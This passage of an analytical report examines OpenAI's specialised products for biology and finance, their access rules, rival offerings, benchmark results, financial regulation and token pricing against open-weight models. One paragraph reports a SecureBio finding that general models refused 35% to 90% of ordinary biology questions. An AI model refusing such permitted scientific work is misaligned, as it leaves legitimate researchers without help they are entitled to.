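To get GPT-Rosalind, an organisation must prove its identity, describe its research, show that it has controls against misuse and limit the model to approved staff. Approval for the Discovery tier doesn't cover the Research tier, which needs another review, and approval for ChatGPT doesn't cover the API.

These rules have costs for legitimate users:

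- An independent scientist without a qualifying organisation can't get the models.
- A laboratory at a German university can't use the academic plan and has to apply through an institutional agreement.
- A software company can't build GPT-Rosalind into a product for other laboratories, because OpenAI only allows internal use.
- A company approved for the Discovery tier gets the older model and stricter monitoring.
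- Approval doesn't automatically turn on zero data retention, so a company with secret research has to check separately how long OpenAI keeps its data.

Safeguards on general models may block scientists' ordinary questions. In an earlier evaluation, SecureBio found that GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in certain biology tests. Checking users in advance should let OpenAI refuse less often, since it knows more about who is asking.

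Restricting the most capable agents can make misuse harder, at least until open-weight models can do the same work. Determined attackers may have other options, since every design program that Claude used in Anthropic's study is open source, and Shanehsazzadeh argues that this puts such projects within reach of any laboratory. But the same study describes the expertise needed to choose and combine the programs as a major barrier, and Claude removed much of it.

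### What rivals offer

Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025. It connects Anthropic's general models to scientific databases and to software that laboratories already use, such as Benchling, a system for recording experiments. Anthropic didn't train a separate biology model for it, so its approach is closer to OpenAI's plug-ins than to GPT-Rosalind.

Anthropic's customers include Sanofi and Novo Nordisk. Novo Nordisk has used Claude to draft clinical study reports, and Anthropic says this cut the drafting time from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. People still have to check the reports, so the whole process can't have sped up as much as the drafting did. Even so, a drug company can measure this kind of saving this year, without waiting for a trial. Novo Nordisk also works with OpenAI, which suggests that large drug companies will buy from several AI companies and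 compare them.

Google DeepMind has the strongest scientific record of the three. Two developers of its AlphaFold system, which predicts the shapes of proteins from their sequences, won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. AlphaProteo, DeepMind's specialised system for designing binders, succeeded against seven of eight targets in laboratory tests, and between 9% and 88% of its designs worked, depending on the target. It failed on TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation. Claude later used open-source programs to design at least one working binder for TNFα.

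Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, uses this kind of technology to design drugs itself:

| Company | What the customer gets | Some named customers or partners |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A specialised biology model, plug-ins and a workspace | Amgen, Moderna, Novo Nordisk |
| Anthropic | General models connected to laboratory software and databases | Sanofi, Novo Nordisk |
| Isomorphic Labs | Potential drugs for targets that the partner chooses | Eli Lilly, Novartis |

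Isomorphic's business comes closest to the drug royalties that Friar and Altman have discussed. In January 2024, Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay it a combined $82.5 million up front, and up to about $2.9 billion more if the drugs reach certain milestones. Drug companies are therefore willing to share the proceeds of a drug with an AI company that designs the molecule. OpenAI would find it harder to ask for the same terms with GPT-Rosalind, because the customer's own scientists do most of the work and could use Claude instead.

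## What does OpenAI offer banks, insurers and investors?

On 10 September 2026, two days after Friar's talk, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Financial Services. It combines ChatGPT with financial data and can produce valuation spreadsheets, research notes and client presentations. OpenAI designed the first version for investment bankers, who advise companies on takeovers and share sales, and for equity researchers, who study listed companies. Insurers and retail banks still have to use OpenAI's more general products.

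Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services* that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, listed finance, cybersecurity and software engineering among the industries OpenAI had chosen to build specific products for. Finance is the only industry on both Turley's list and Friar's.

### The products

| Product | What it does for a financial firm | Who can use it |
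|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Financial Services | Researches companies and builds spreadsheets, notes and slides, with some financial data included | Institutions that OpenAI approves and that have a ChatGPT Enterprise account |
| ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets | Builds, explains and edits spreadsheets | Users of all ChatGPT plans |
| Data connectors | Bring market data and a firm's own files into ChatGPT | ChatGPT customers, who may also need a subscription from the data supplier |
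| Frontier | Runs agents across a company's systems | Business customers |
| API | Lets firms and software companies build their own tools | Developers |

The main selling point of the finance version is its data. In OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026), the company describes three ways to get it:

- Some data comes with the product, including company accounts from Daloopa, information on private companies from PitchBook and Crunchbase, and news from LSEG, which owns the London Stock Exchange. Customers don't need separate contracts for it.
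- OpenAI is working with suppliers such as Moody's and S&P Capital IQ on a shared sign-in, so that ChatGPT can recognise what a user's firm already subscribes to.
- More than 50 connectors link ChatGPT to other services, such as FactSet. They use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to software and data.

Forlini also mentions Bloomberg as a subscription that banks can connect, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't.

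OpenAI hosts and indexes the built-in data, which lets it link a figure to the exact table or passage it came from. In OpenAI's example, a banker looking at adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit that leaves out certain costs, can open the supporting note to see which costs the company left out.

Users can set the model, GPT-6 Astra, to low, medium or high effort. Higher effort uses more tokens and costs more. OpenAI showed reporters sample slides that it said had taken about ten minutes to make. OpenAI does not publish a price for the product.

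ChatGPT for Excel is older and much easier to get. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026) announced a test version in March, and OpenAI made the product available on all plans in May. It works inside the spreadsheet, changes nothing without the user's permission and links its explanations to the cells they refer to. OpenAI warned in March that complex formulas might still need correcting by hand.

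Bank employees also do a lot of work outside spreadsheets and slides. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites* (2026) describes an employee who reads a balance on a decades-old terminal and types it into a newer web form. Replacing the old system takes years, so a bank might prefer an agent that operates both screens as the employee does.

Agents that operate computers aren't yet reliable enough for a bank to let them work on customers' accounts unsupervised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6%, with partial credit, on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Copying a balance from one screen to another is easier than many of the tasks in that test, so an agent should do better at it, but a bank would still want a second program to check afterwards that the two screens match.

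Other companies build finance tools on OpenAI's API. *Model ML completes finance work more efficiently with GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a start-up whose software makes a tearsheet, a short summary of a company, in five minutes instead of about an hour.

OpenAI's personal-finance feature is a separate product for consumers. According to iAfrica, ChatGPT users can link accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions through the connection service Plaid and see their spending, subscriptions and investments on one screen.

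### How OpenAI taught its models banking

In October 2025, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Looks to Replace the Drudgery of Junior Bankers' Workload* (2025) revealed a secret OpenAI project code-named Mercury. OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers, including some from Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. A financial model is a spreadsheet that forecasts a company's results or the effects of a deal. Their work covered restructurings, stock market listings and other transactions.

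Applicants had a 20-minute interview with a chatbot, then took a test on financial statements and another on modelling, Fortune (2025) reported.

Mercury was cheap by OpenAI's standards. If 100 people each worked 20 hours a week, their pay would total about $16 million a year.

OpenAI's scores on its own investment banking benchmark then rose from 43.7% for GPT-5 to 87.3% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The benchmark's tasks include building a linked income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement. Mercury may well have contributed, since OpenAI credits work with "industry practitioners". But OpenAI doesn't mention the project, and GPT-5.4 was also a better model in general.

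Morgan Stanley and the investment bank Evercore now play a similar role as design partners for the finance product. OpenAI says their work will inform further training of the models. The two banks could get a product that suits them, but their competitors can buy it too, so they have to decide how much of their expertise to share.

### A valuation, step by step

Suppose an analyst asks for a valuation of a company that makes industrial pumps. One standard method is discounted cash flow, which estimates the cash the company will generate and gives less weight to cash that arrives later.

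1. The agent finds the latest annual report. It records $100 million of free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment), $300 million of debt after subtracting cash, and 50 million shares.
2. It assumes that the cash flow will grow by 5% a year for five years and by 2% a year after that.
3. It discounts future cash by 9% a year. The first five years are worth about $450 million today and all later years about $1.21 billion, which makes roughly $1.66 billion in total.
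4. It subtracts the debt and divides the rest by the number of shares, which gives about $27 a share.
5. It writes the calculation into a spreadsheet as formulas, links each input to its source and puts the result into the bank's template.
6. The analyst checks the sources, tries other assumptions and corrects the spreadsheet before a senior banker sees it.

Errors can occur at almost every step, and citations help the analyst catch only some of them. If the agent misreads the $300 million of debt as $30 million, the analyst can click on the figure and see the mistake. But if the agent misses a $200 million pension shortfall in a note to the accounts, the citation for the debt will still be correct, even though counting the shortfall would reduce the value of the shares to about $23. To catch the omission, the analyst would have to read the notes or work through a list of liabilities that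 companies often report there.

A spreadsheet can also show the right answer but be useless for testing other assumptions. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 typed most of the key values into its financial models as fixed numbers instead of formulas. If the agent did this in the pump valuation, the price would stay at $27 when the analyst changed the growth rate. Changing an input is therefore a quick way to catch the error.

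Some mistakes come from a poor understanding of finance. In a merger model, an agent using GPT-5.4 added $75 million of expected cost savings to revenue instead of subtracting it from expenses. If bankers valued the merged company at twice its revenue, this would add $150 million to the price. Combined revenue should equal the sum of the two companies' revenues unless someone has forecast extra sales, so a simple check would catch the error. In another test, an agent gave a company's revenue as $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next.

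The hardest errors to catch are in the assumptions, because no source contains the right answer. If the agent assumed long-run growth of 3% instead of 2%, it would value the pump company's shares at about $31 each, or 16% more. Someone has to judge whether 3% growth is realistic.

*OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers* (Lucy, 2026) describes the product as a possible threat to junior analysts. Analysts learn to spot bad financial models by building their own by hand, so hiring far fewer junior analysts could also later leave a bank short of people who can check the agent's work.

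### How well do current models do?

OpenAI hasn't published the tasks in its internal benchmark, so outsiders can't tell how hard they are. The same model looks much weaker on BankerToolBench, which Lau and colleagues released a month after OpenAI reported the 87.3% score.

The test has 100 tasks, designed with the help of 502 current and former investment bankers. Human bankers needed five hours for an average task and 21 hours for the longest. The agent gets a request, data files and access to market data and company filings, and has to produce finished spreadsheets, slides or reports. An AI grader checks the files against a list of about 150 criteria, giving more weight to the important ones. The grader agreed with human bankers about as often as they agreed with one another.

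GPT-5.4 did best of the nine models, but failed nearly half of the criteria. Only 16% of its work scored high enough that bankers would typically want no more than light edits. Bankers who looked at a selection of the models' work found nothing they would send on unchanged.

Both results can be right, because OpenAI's tasks may be shorter or its grading more lenient. A bank should still give more weight to BankerToolBench because it describes its methods in detail and publishes its tasks.

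The April scores are already out of date. LLM Stats lists a score of 76.1% for MiniMax M3, a Chinese model. However, Lau and colleagues found that even work scoring above 95% could contain a mistake that made it unfit for a client, so a bank can't tell from a rising score how much checking it can stop doing.

More recent results come from Finance Agent, a test by the evaluation company Vals AI. Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* ranked these models highest on 19 November 2026:

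| Model | Developer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 69.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 67.9% |

The leading models have similar scores on Vals AI's Finance Agent test, and none of the top three is OpenAI's. The test asks questions about public companies that a second- or third-year analyst should be able to answer. According to *Finance Agent v2* (Vals AI, 2026), the previous version gave agents two hours and six tools, including a calculator and a search of company filings. Some facts were "dealbreakers", and an answer that got one wrong scored zero.

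In June the best model scored 57.9% on that version, but no model exceeded 23% on questions about financial modelling. Models were much better at finding and summarising information. The November scores are higher, though changes to the test may account for part of the rise.

The marking can also be questionable. One published example asked whether the health insurer Centene had to pay rebates to policyholders in 2020 or 2025, and the expected answer was that it owed none in either year. A model answered that Centene owed none if treated as a single health plan, but that some of its local plans owed rebates, and cited an $87.5 million payment in Missouri. The answer lost marks, although it may have been more accurate than the expected one.

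Model ML, the start-up that makes tearsheets, tested GPT-6 Astra on the kinds of work its own customers do. It published these scores, with the estimated cost of each task in brackets:

| Type of work | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial calculations | 93.2 ($6.92) | 92.5 ($5.23) | 92.4 ($0.97) |
| Financial workflows | 72.4 ($1.61) | 60.0 ($1.82) | 76.3 ($0.45) |
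| Finding facts across several documents | 78.7 ($2.11) | not given | 63.2 ($0.45) |
| Making slides | 80.9 ($4.65) | 80.8 ($12.71) | not given |

All three developers have since released newer models. Model ML is also an OpenAI customer and sells software that picks the best model for each task, so it benefits from the finding that no model is best at everything. The result is still plausible, and it suggests that OpenAI's advantage is in searching many documents, while a much cheaper Google model does calculations about as well.

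The $6 difference in the first row hardly matters for a single valuation. It would pay for less than four minutes of an analyst who costs $100 an hour, so avoiding one error would justify using the more expensive model. But a fund that analyses 5,000 companies every week would save about $30,000 a week with the cheaper model.

OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, may have improved the company's position. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks it first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including finance and quantitative trading. The overall ranking doesn't establish that the model is the best at finance.

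### Who uses OpenAI's products?

The largest deployment with a published number is at BBVA, the Spanish bank whose credit-risk tool an OpenAI engineer helped to redesign. In the podcast interview that 赵 transcribed, Friar said that the bank was introducing OpenAI's technology to 120,000 employees and that each saved several hours a week. (The transcript calls the bank "BBB", but the description fits BBVA.)

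BBVA had about 11,000 ChatGPT accounts when the two companies announced the expansion in December 2025. They said users were saving nearly three hours a week on routine work. If all 120,000 employees saved as much time, the bank would gain about 360,000 hours a week, the equivalent of 9,000 full-time staff.

That is probably too optimistic. The first people to get accounts are often the keenest, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. The figure also comes from the companies, and there appears to be no public comparison with similar employees who lacked access. Even if employees do save three hours, the bank benefits only if they use the time well.

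The evidence for other customers is thinner:

- **Goldman Sachs:** Dresser didn't say how many of the bank's employees use OpenAI's products or what for. It also uses Anthropic's Claude to automate accounting and compliance work, according to a CNBC report from February.
- **State Farm:** The American insurer uses Frontier to build and manage agents. OpenAI hasn't published results.
- **LSEG:** About 4,000 employees were due to get ChatGPT Enterprise, according to PYMNTS's *LSEG Brings Market Data Into ChatGPT*. LSEG also supplies data to OpenAI, so this was part of a wider deal.
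- **Hg:** The investment firm's head of AI said that ChatGPT had "materially accelerated" research and due diligence, but gave no figure.

These names show that large financial firms are willing to buy from OpenAI, but not how much money the firms make or save by doing so.

### What the rules require

In 2011 American banking supervisors issued guidance that asked banks to test models before using them, have independent staff challenge them and keep monitoring the results. These checks are harder to do on ChatGPT than on a traditional credit formula, because ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question and a bank can't inspect the model's parameters.

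A bank can still test ChatGPT on a few hundred tasks whose answers it knows. But the results apply only to the model it tested, and OpenAI promises to add newer models to the finance product as it releases them. When GPT-6 Astra launched, company administrators had to switch it on, which gave banks time to repeat their tests before using it.

American rules also require brokers to keep many business communications for at least three years. Since 2021, regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion over staff who did business on personal phones and apps such as WhatsApp. OpenAI lets compliance teams export "supported" logs to their own archives and lets administrators choose how long ChatGPT keeps data. A firm therefore has to check that the logs include everything it must keep, and export them before ChatGPT deletes the originals.

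Banks have to keep some information from their own staff as well as from outsiders. Bankers advising on a secret takeover mustn't let colleagues who trade the companies' shares or write research on them find out. If one ChatGPT workspace could search everyone's files, it might reveal the deal in reply to an innocent question. To prevent this, OpenAI lets a bank create separate workspaces for different teams. It also says it doesn't train models on business customers' data by default.

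FINRA, which regulates American brokers, reminded firms in 2024 that its existing rules apply when they use AI. A broker who passes on a bad recommendation from ChatGPT is still responsible for it. This is one reason for firms to start with research and slides, which an employee can check before a client sees them.

Decisions about individuals face stricter legal requirements. An American lender that refuses someone credit has to give specific reasons, so it needs to know why a model recommended the refusal. The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for individuals' credit scoring and for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. An insurer can therefore more easily use an agent to summarise a claim than to set someone's premium.

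Supervisors also worry about many firms depending on the same AI company. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies, warned in a 2024 report that a failure at one supplier could disrupt many institutions at once. It also warned that firms using similar models might make similar trades, which could worsen a market panic.

This concern is more relevant because OpenAI hopes its finance product will be the only one that large banks need. Turley called it "the canonical product we are hoping the industry adopts". Banks can reduce the first risk by keeping a second supplier ready. Microsoft and Amazon also offer GPT-6 Astra through their clouds, which would help if OpenAI's own service went down, but not if the fault were in the model.

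European authorities can directly oversee technology companies that they consider critical to finance. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including Microsoft, Bloomberg and a part of LSEG, but not OpenAI.

### Rivals' products

Anthropic launched a version of Claude for financial analysis in July 2025, 14 months before OpenAI launched its finance product. Anthropic also had an Excel tool before OpenAI did. EMARKETER's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT tools for financial services* describes OpenAI's spreadsheet tool as a direct competitor to Claude for Finance and Claude in Excel.

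Anthropic also published more specific customer claims at its launch. The manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund estimated that Claude had raised productivity by about 20%, or 213,000 hours. The insurer AIG said it could review new business more than five times as fast, while the accuracy of its data rose from 75% to over 90%. Like BBVA's, these are the customers' own estimates. AIG's is more useful to other insurers because it covers a particular task and includes both speed and accuracy.

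OpenAI's built-in data could make its product easier to start using, but it is unlikely to give OpenAI a lasting advantage because the data suppliers want to sell to everyone. LSEG aims to make its data available in whatever AI product its clients use, and had already made a similar agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI's connectors use MCP, a standard that Anthropic created, so a supplier that builds a connector for one company's models can usually offer it to the other's customers too.

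The data companies also sell their own AI tools. Bloomberg, for example, began adding AI summaries of companies' earnings calls to its terminal in 2024. Its customers already use the terminal to follow prices, message other traders and place orders, none of which ChatGPT replaces. An analyst who spends the day on a Bloomberg terminal may find its assistant more convenient, even if OpenAI's model writes better reports.

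The largest banks can also build the interface themselves and rent the models. JPMorgan's LLM Suite, open to about 200,000 employees, uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Morgan Stanley built an assistant for its financial advisers on OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, long before it helped design ChatGPT for Financial Services. OpenAI earns money when such a system uses its models, but the bank chooses the model for each task. A bank could run financial calculations on Gemini 3.8 Flash for about a seventh of what GPT-6 Astra costs, according to Model ML's figures, and its employees might not notice the change.

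## What does OpenAI charge, and can it undercut open-weight models?

OpenAI charges for most of its products by the seat or by the token, and it is experimenting with charging for results. It changed its token prices several times in 2026. By late September, its cheapest model cost about a tenth of what its predecessor had cost in early July, while its new flagship cost more than the old one.

### Seats, tokens and results

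| Method | What the customer pays for | What the customer risks | What OpenAI risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per seat | An account for each employee | Paying for accounts that nobody uses | Heavy users who cost more to serve than they pay |
| Per token | The text the model reads and writes | Paying for long attempts that fail | Customers using less than expected |
| Per outcome | Each result that meets an agreed definition | Paying for results it would have got anyway | Paying for the computing behind every failure |

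OpenAI mixes the first two. A seat plan for Codex or ChatGPT Work comes with a quota of credits, which expensive models use up faster. Output tokens cost five or six times as much as input tokens, and text that the model has recently read and stored costs 90% less to read again. Customers can also pay twice the price to run GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of OpenAI's summer models, up to 2.5 times as fast.

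### An outcome-based contract in numbers

Suppose an insurer gets 100,000 customer questions a month, and each costs it $6 for a person to answer. OpenAI supplies an agent that tries to answer them all, at a computing cost of 40 cents per attempt. The insurer could pay $2 for each question the agent resolves, or it could pay for tokens, which come to 80 cents per attempt. The monthly results depend on how good the agent is:

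| | Agent resolves 60% | Agent resolves 15% |
|---|---|---|
| **Paying per outcome** | | |
| OpenAI's revenue minus computing | $80,000 | −$10,000 |
| Insurer's saving | $240,000 | $60,000 |
| **Paying per token** | | |
| OpenAI's revenue minus computing | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Insurer's saving | $280,000 | $10,000 |

The insurer pays more under the outcome contract if the agent works well, in exchange for protection if it works badly. OpenAI recovers its computing costs if the agent resolves at least one question in five.

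That break-even point assumes that failures cost the same as successes, but a stuck agent often keeps trying, which makes its failures cost more. If a failed attempt cost $1.20, the agent would have to resolve 43% of the questions for OpenAI to cover its computing costs. OpenAI could make the agent give up sooner, but then the insurer's staff would get more of the hard questions. Cheap models help because they also reduce the cost of failed attempts.

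The two companies also have to agree on what "resolved" means. Intercom, a customer-service software company, has charged 99 cents per resolution for its Fin agent since 2023. It counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help, but some who leave have given up. If customers phoned the next week about 10,000 of the insurer's 60,000 resolved questions, $20,000 of the monthly bill would be in dispute.

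The agent also may not have caused the whole result. If 20,000 of those customers would have found the answer on the insurer's website, the agent saved the cost of answering only 40,000 questions, and the insurer's real saving is $120,000, not $240,000. To measure this, the insurer could send a random tenth of its customers to the old system and compare the two groups. That takes time, and it means withholding a product that both companies want to use.

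Charging for results is easy in customer service because the results arrive within minutes. It is harder in chip design, where the customer's own engineers might have found the same saving a month later, as Brockman said of Jalapeño. In finance, a regulator can block a takeover even if the bank's spreadsheet was good. With a drug, OpenAI could wait a decade or more to be paid.

OpenAI has disclosed very little about its own attempts to charge by outcome. Hu names no customer, price or definition of an outcome, and none appears to be public. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age*, from July, argues that customers should choose a model by the economics of the whole task. This is good advice, but it applies equally to customers who pay by the token.

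### The Luna price cut

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, gives the original prices of OpenAI's three summer models in *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). On 9 July it listed Luna, the cheapest, at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens.

On 30 July OpenAI cut both prices by 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20. It also cut the price of Terra, the middle model, by 20% and left Sol's unchanged. Amazon passed the cuts on to customers who use the models through its cloud, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026). Customers lately seemed to care much more about price than about which model was best, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

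Friar said the cut helped raise Luna's usage about tenfold. If usage means billed tokens, it has to rise fivefold to keep revenue where it was, because each token now sells for a fifth of the old price. A tenfold rise doubles revenue, while OpenAI's computers do ten times the work.

Whether OpenAI makes more profit depends on what Luna costs to run, which the company doesn't publish. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that better software cut the cost of serving the model by 20% and made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Those savings are much too small to offset an 80% price cut. Either Luna already had a very large profit margin, or OpenAI had other savings, or it accepted a much thinner margin.

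Suppose the $1 million of tokens originally cost $100,000 to serve. If the cost per token fell by 20%, serving ten times as many tokens would cost $800,000, and gross profit would rise from $900,000 to $1.2 million. But if the original cost was $200,000, gross profit would fall from $800,000 to $400,000. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's gross profit rises only if serving Luna originally cost less than about 14% of its original price. Jalapeño may eventually make it easier to increase profit this way.

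Revenue from the tenfold increase was probably lower than this. Subscribers who use Luna in Codex or ChatGPT Work now spend fewer credits on it but pay the same monthly fee, so their extra usage may bring in no revenue. Some customers will also have moved work to Luna from Terra or Sol. At July's prices, a token cost 96% less on Luna than on Sol.

The price cut may not have caused all of the increase either. Luna had been out for only about three weeks on 30 July, and usage of a new model normally grows as developers try it and add it to their software.

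Some outside evidence suggests that usage did soar. OpenCode's *Compare AI models* tracks usage on a coding tool that works with many companies' models. It counted 7.1 trillion Luna tokens in roughly the two months to 28 September, nearly 15 times the earlier level (an increase of 1,379%). If the earlier level comes from the previous two months, the increase is inflated, because Luna was on sale for less than half of that time.

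The cut can't explain much of July's revenue growth, because it took effect two days before the end of the month.

### Is Luna cheaper than GLM 5.3?

Friar compared Luna with Z.ai's flagship model, GLM 5.3, rented through a cloud provider. These were the list prices in September, per million tokens:

| Model and seller | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, from OpenAI | $0.20 | $1.20 |
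| GLM 5.3, from Z.ai | $1.40 | $4.40 |

Cloud providers charge similar amounts for GLM. Cloudflare lists it at Z.ai's price, and the price tracker CloudPrice lists a smaller host, Aiand, at $1.00 for input and $4.00 for output. Even at Aiand's prices, GLM costs five times as much as Luna for input and more than three times as much for output.

A job that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 costs $0.32 on Luna and $1.84 on GLM at Z.ai's price. At Luna's original price, the same job would have cost $1.60, so Friar's claim would have been barely true without the price cut.

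Assuming the same ratio of input to output, OpenCode's users would have paid about $2.1 million for their 7.1 trillion Luna tokens and about $2.3 million for the 1.4 trillion GLM tokens they used over the same two months. A model can therefore be very popular without bringing in much money. At a run rate of $40 billion, $2.1 million is about 0.03% of what OpenAI earns in two months.

List prices don't settle the question, because one model may need many more tokens than another to do the same task. Artificial Analysis measures this by adding up the cost of every token a model uses on its Intelligence Index, a set of tests that covers office work, coding and science:

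| Version of the index | GLM 5.3 score | GLM 5.3 cost per task | Luna score | Luna cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 60 | $0.68 | 51 | about $0.04 |
| September 2026 | 45 | $2.01 | 35 | $0.09 |

The summer figures for GLM come from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Luna's cost of $0.04 is its July result of $0.21 reduced by 80%. The September figures come from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* and *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Luna*. Scores fell between the two versions because the tests changed, so only scores in the same row are comparable. Luna's September figures are for its second-highest effort setting, and it scored 38 at the highest.

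Luna is therefore far cheaper per task than one would expect from its list price. In September GLM cost 22 times as much per task as Luna, but its tokens cost only about four to seven times as much, so it must have used more of them. GLM wrote about 71,000 output tokens per task, which accounted for only $0.31 of its $2.01 cost per task. Nearly all the rest must have been spent on input, because an agent rereads its files and earlier steps each time it acts. Luna's price advantage is largest on input.

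But Friar's comparison leaves out that GLM is also the better model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes Luna as roughly equivalent to "nano", the smallest tier of earlier models, so Friar was comparing the price of OpenAI's smallest model with that of a rival's largest.

Whether the better model is worth the money depends on what a failure costs. Suppose GLM completes ten more tasks out of every hundred than Luna. At September's costs, using GLM would add $192 to the bill for those hundred tasks, or $19.20 for each failure avoided. That is far too much for sorting emails but a bargain for fixing software, where an engineer might spend an hour on each failure.

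OpenAI's advantage mostly disappears against small open-weight models, which would be a fairer comparison. Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash in August. At the start of December, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash* listed it at $0.15 and $0.50, less than Luna cost when Friar spoke. On the index's latest version, Flash scored 28 at $0.58 per task, while the full GLM 5.3 scored 32 at $5.01, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3*. Flash's main weakness is speed. It took an average of 43 minutes per task, compared with 25 for the full model.

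### Prices since September

On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that OpenAI confirmed these prices are permanent. The new Luna costs less than GLM-5.3-Flash for input and the same for output. The gap that Friar described had grown by early December, when the full GLM 5.3 still cost $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output, 14 times and nearly nine times Luna's prices.

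Some rivals are still cheaper. Franzen's price table lists MiMo-V2.6-Flash, from China's Xiaomi, at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. A version of Meta's Muse Spark costs $0.10 and $0.20. For a job with ten input tokens for every output token, GPT-6 Luna comes to $0.15, MiMo to about $0.17 and Muse Spark to $0.12. At these prices, a company would do better to compare the quality of the models' work than their price.

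OpenAI's flagship prices rose. In July, Sol cost $5 and $30. GPT-6 Astra, which replaced it as the flagship in September, costs $10 and $50. OpenAI had reduced Sol's prices to $4 and $20 by late September. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra cost only about 60% more per task than Sol at the highest effort setting, because it used fewer tokens. Astra also matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost.

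This pricing makes commercial sense because only a few companies can supply a model that does an analyst's or a chip engineer's work, while many can supply one that summarises documents.

### Running the model in-house

Friar's comparison doesn't cover companies that run GLM 5.3 on their own computers, which Z.ai's licence allows for commercial use. These companies pay for hardware and staff instead of paying per token.

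GLM 5.3 has 753 billion parameters. At one byte each they take up 753 gigabytes, so the model needs a server with about eight high-end AI chips. If each chip costs $3 an hour to rent, the server costs about $210,000 a year, whether anyone uses it or not. For the same money, with ten input tokens for every output token, a company could buy:

- about 126 billion tokens of GLM 5.3 from Z.ai
- about 720 billion tokens of GPT-5.6 Luna
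- about 1.5 trillion tokens of GPT-6 Luna.

To beat GPT-5.6 Luna on price, the server would have to process about 23,000 tokens a second around the clock. A specialist host with many customers might manage that. A company that used the server only during a 40-hour work week would leave it idle three-quarters of the time, making each token about four times as expensive. The cost also depends on the chips and software. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* found that, in one fast setting, serving the model cost up to five times as much per token on AMD's chips as on Nvidia's, and attributed the gap to AMD's software.

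Smaller models are much easier to run. Willison (2026) points out in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this open-weight model matched GPT-5.6 Luna's best score in August with only 27 billion parameters. It fits on a single chip, which costs about $26,000 a year at $3 an hour. The same money would buy 90 billion tokens of GPT-5.6 Luna or about 190 billion of GPT-6 Luna, so the September price cut roughly doubled the number of tokens a company must use before it saves money by running Qwen itself.

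Luna is therefore cheaper for most companies with modest or irregular demand. A company with a constant stream of simple work can probably spend less with a small open-weight model. Others will run their own models whatever Luna costs, because they don't want to send chip designs or patient records to an outside company.

### Do customers get their money back?

A low price per token doesn't guarantee customers a return on their spending. On 11 August OpenAI published a study of how companies use its products. *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question* (Forlini, 2026) cites a table in the study that shows no statistically significant link between how much a company's employees use AI and its revenue per employee, once the researchers controlled for other factors.

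Forlini explains in a corrected article that the revenue figures date from before the employees started using ChatGPT, so they can't show whether it raised or lowered revenue. The table only shows that companies with higher revenue per employee didn't go on to use ChatGPT more heavily. Forlini asks why OpenAI didn't extend the study to revenue after adoption, the comparison customers need. Two of the five authors are academics whom OpenAI paid as contractors, and the other three are OpenAI employees.

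OpenAI emphasises the gap between heavy and typical users. Its *Enterprise signals* ranks business customers each month by how many tokens OpenAI's models generate per active user. In June, the top tenth, which OpenAI calls "frontier firms", had 8.3 times as many tokens per user as companies in the middle, up from 2.6 times in January. Codex produced 64% of enterprise customers' output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT.

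These figures show that some companies have handed a lot of work to agents. They don't show that those companies are doing better, because OpenAI defines a frontier firm by its token use, not by its profits or output. An agent that fails five times before it succeeds also uses more tokens than one that succeeds on the first try, and a customer who pays by the token is charged for the failed attempts too. OpenAI acknowledges that tokens are "an imperfect measure of business value".

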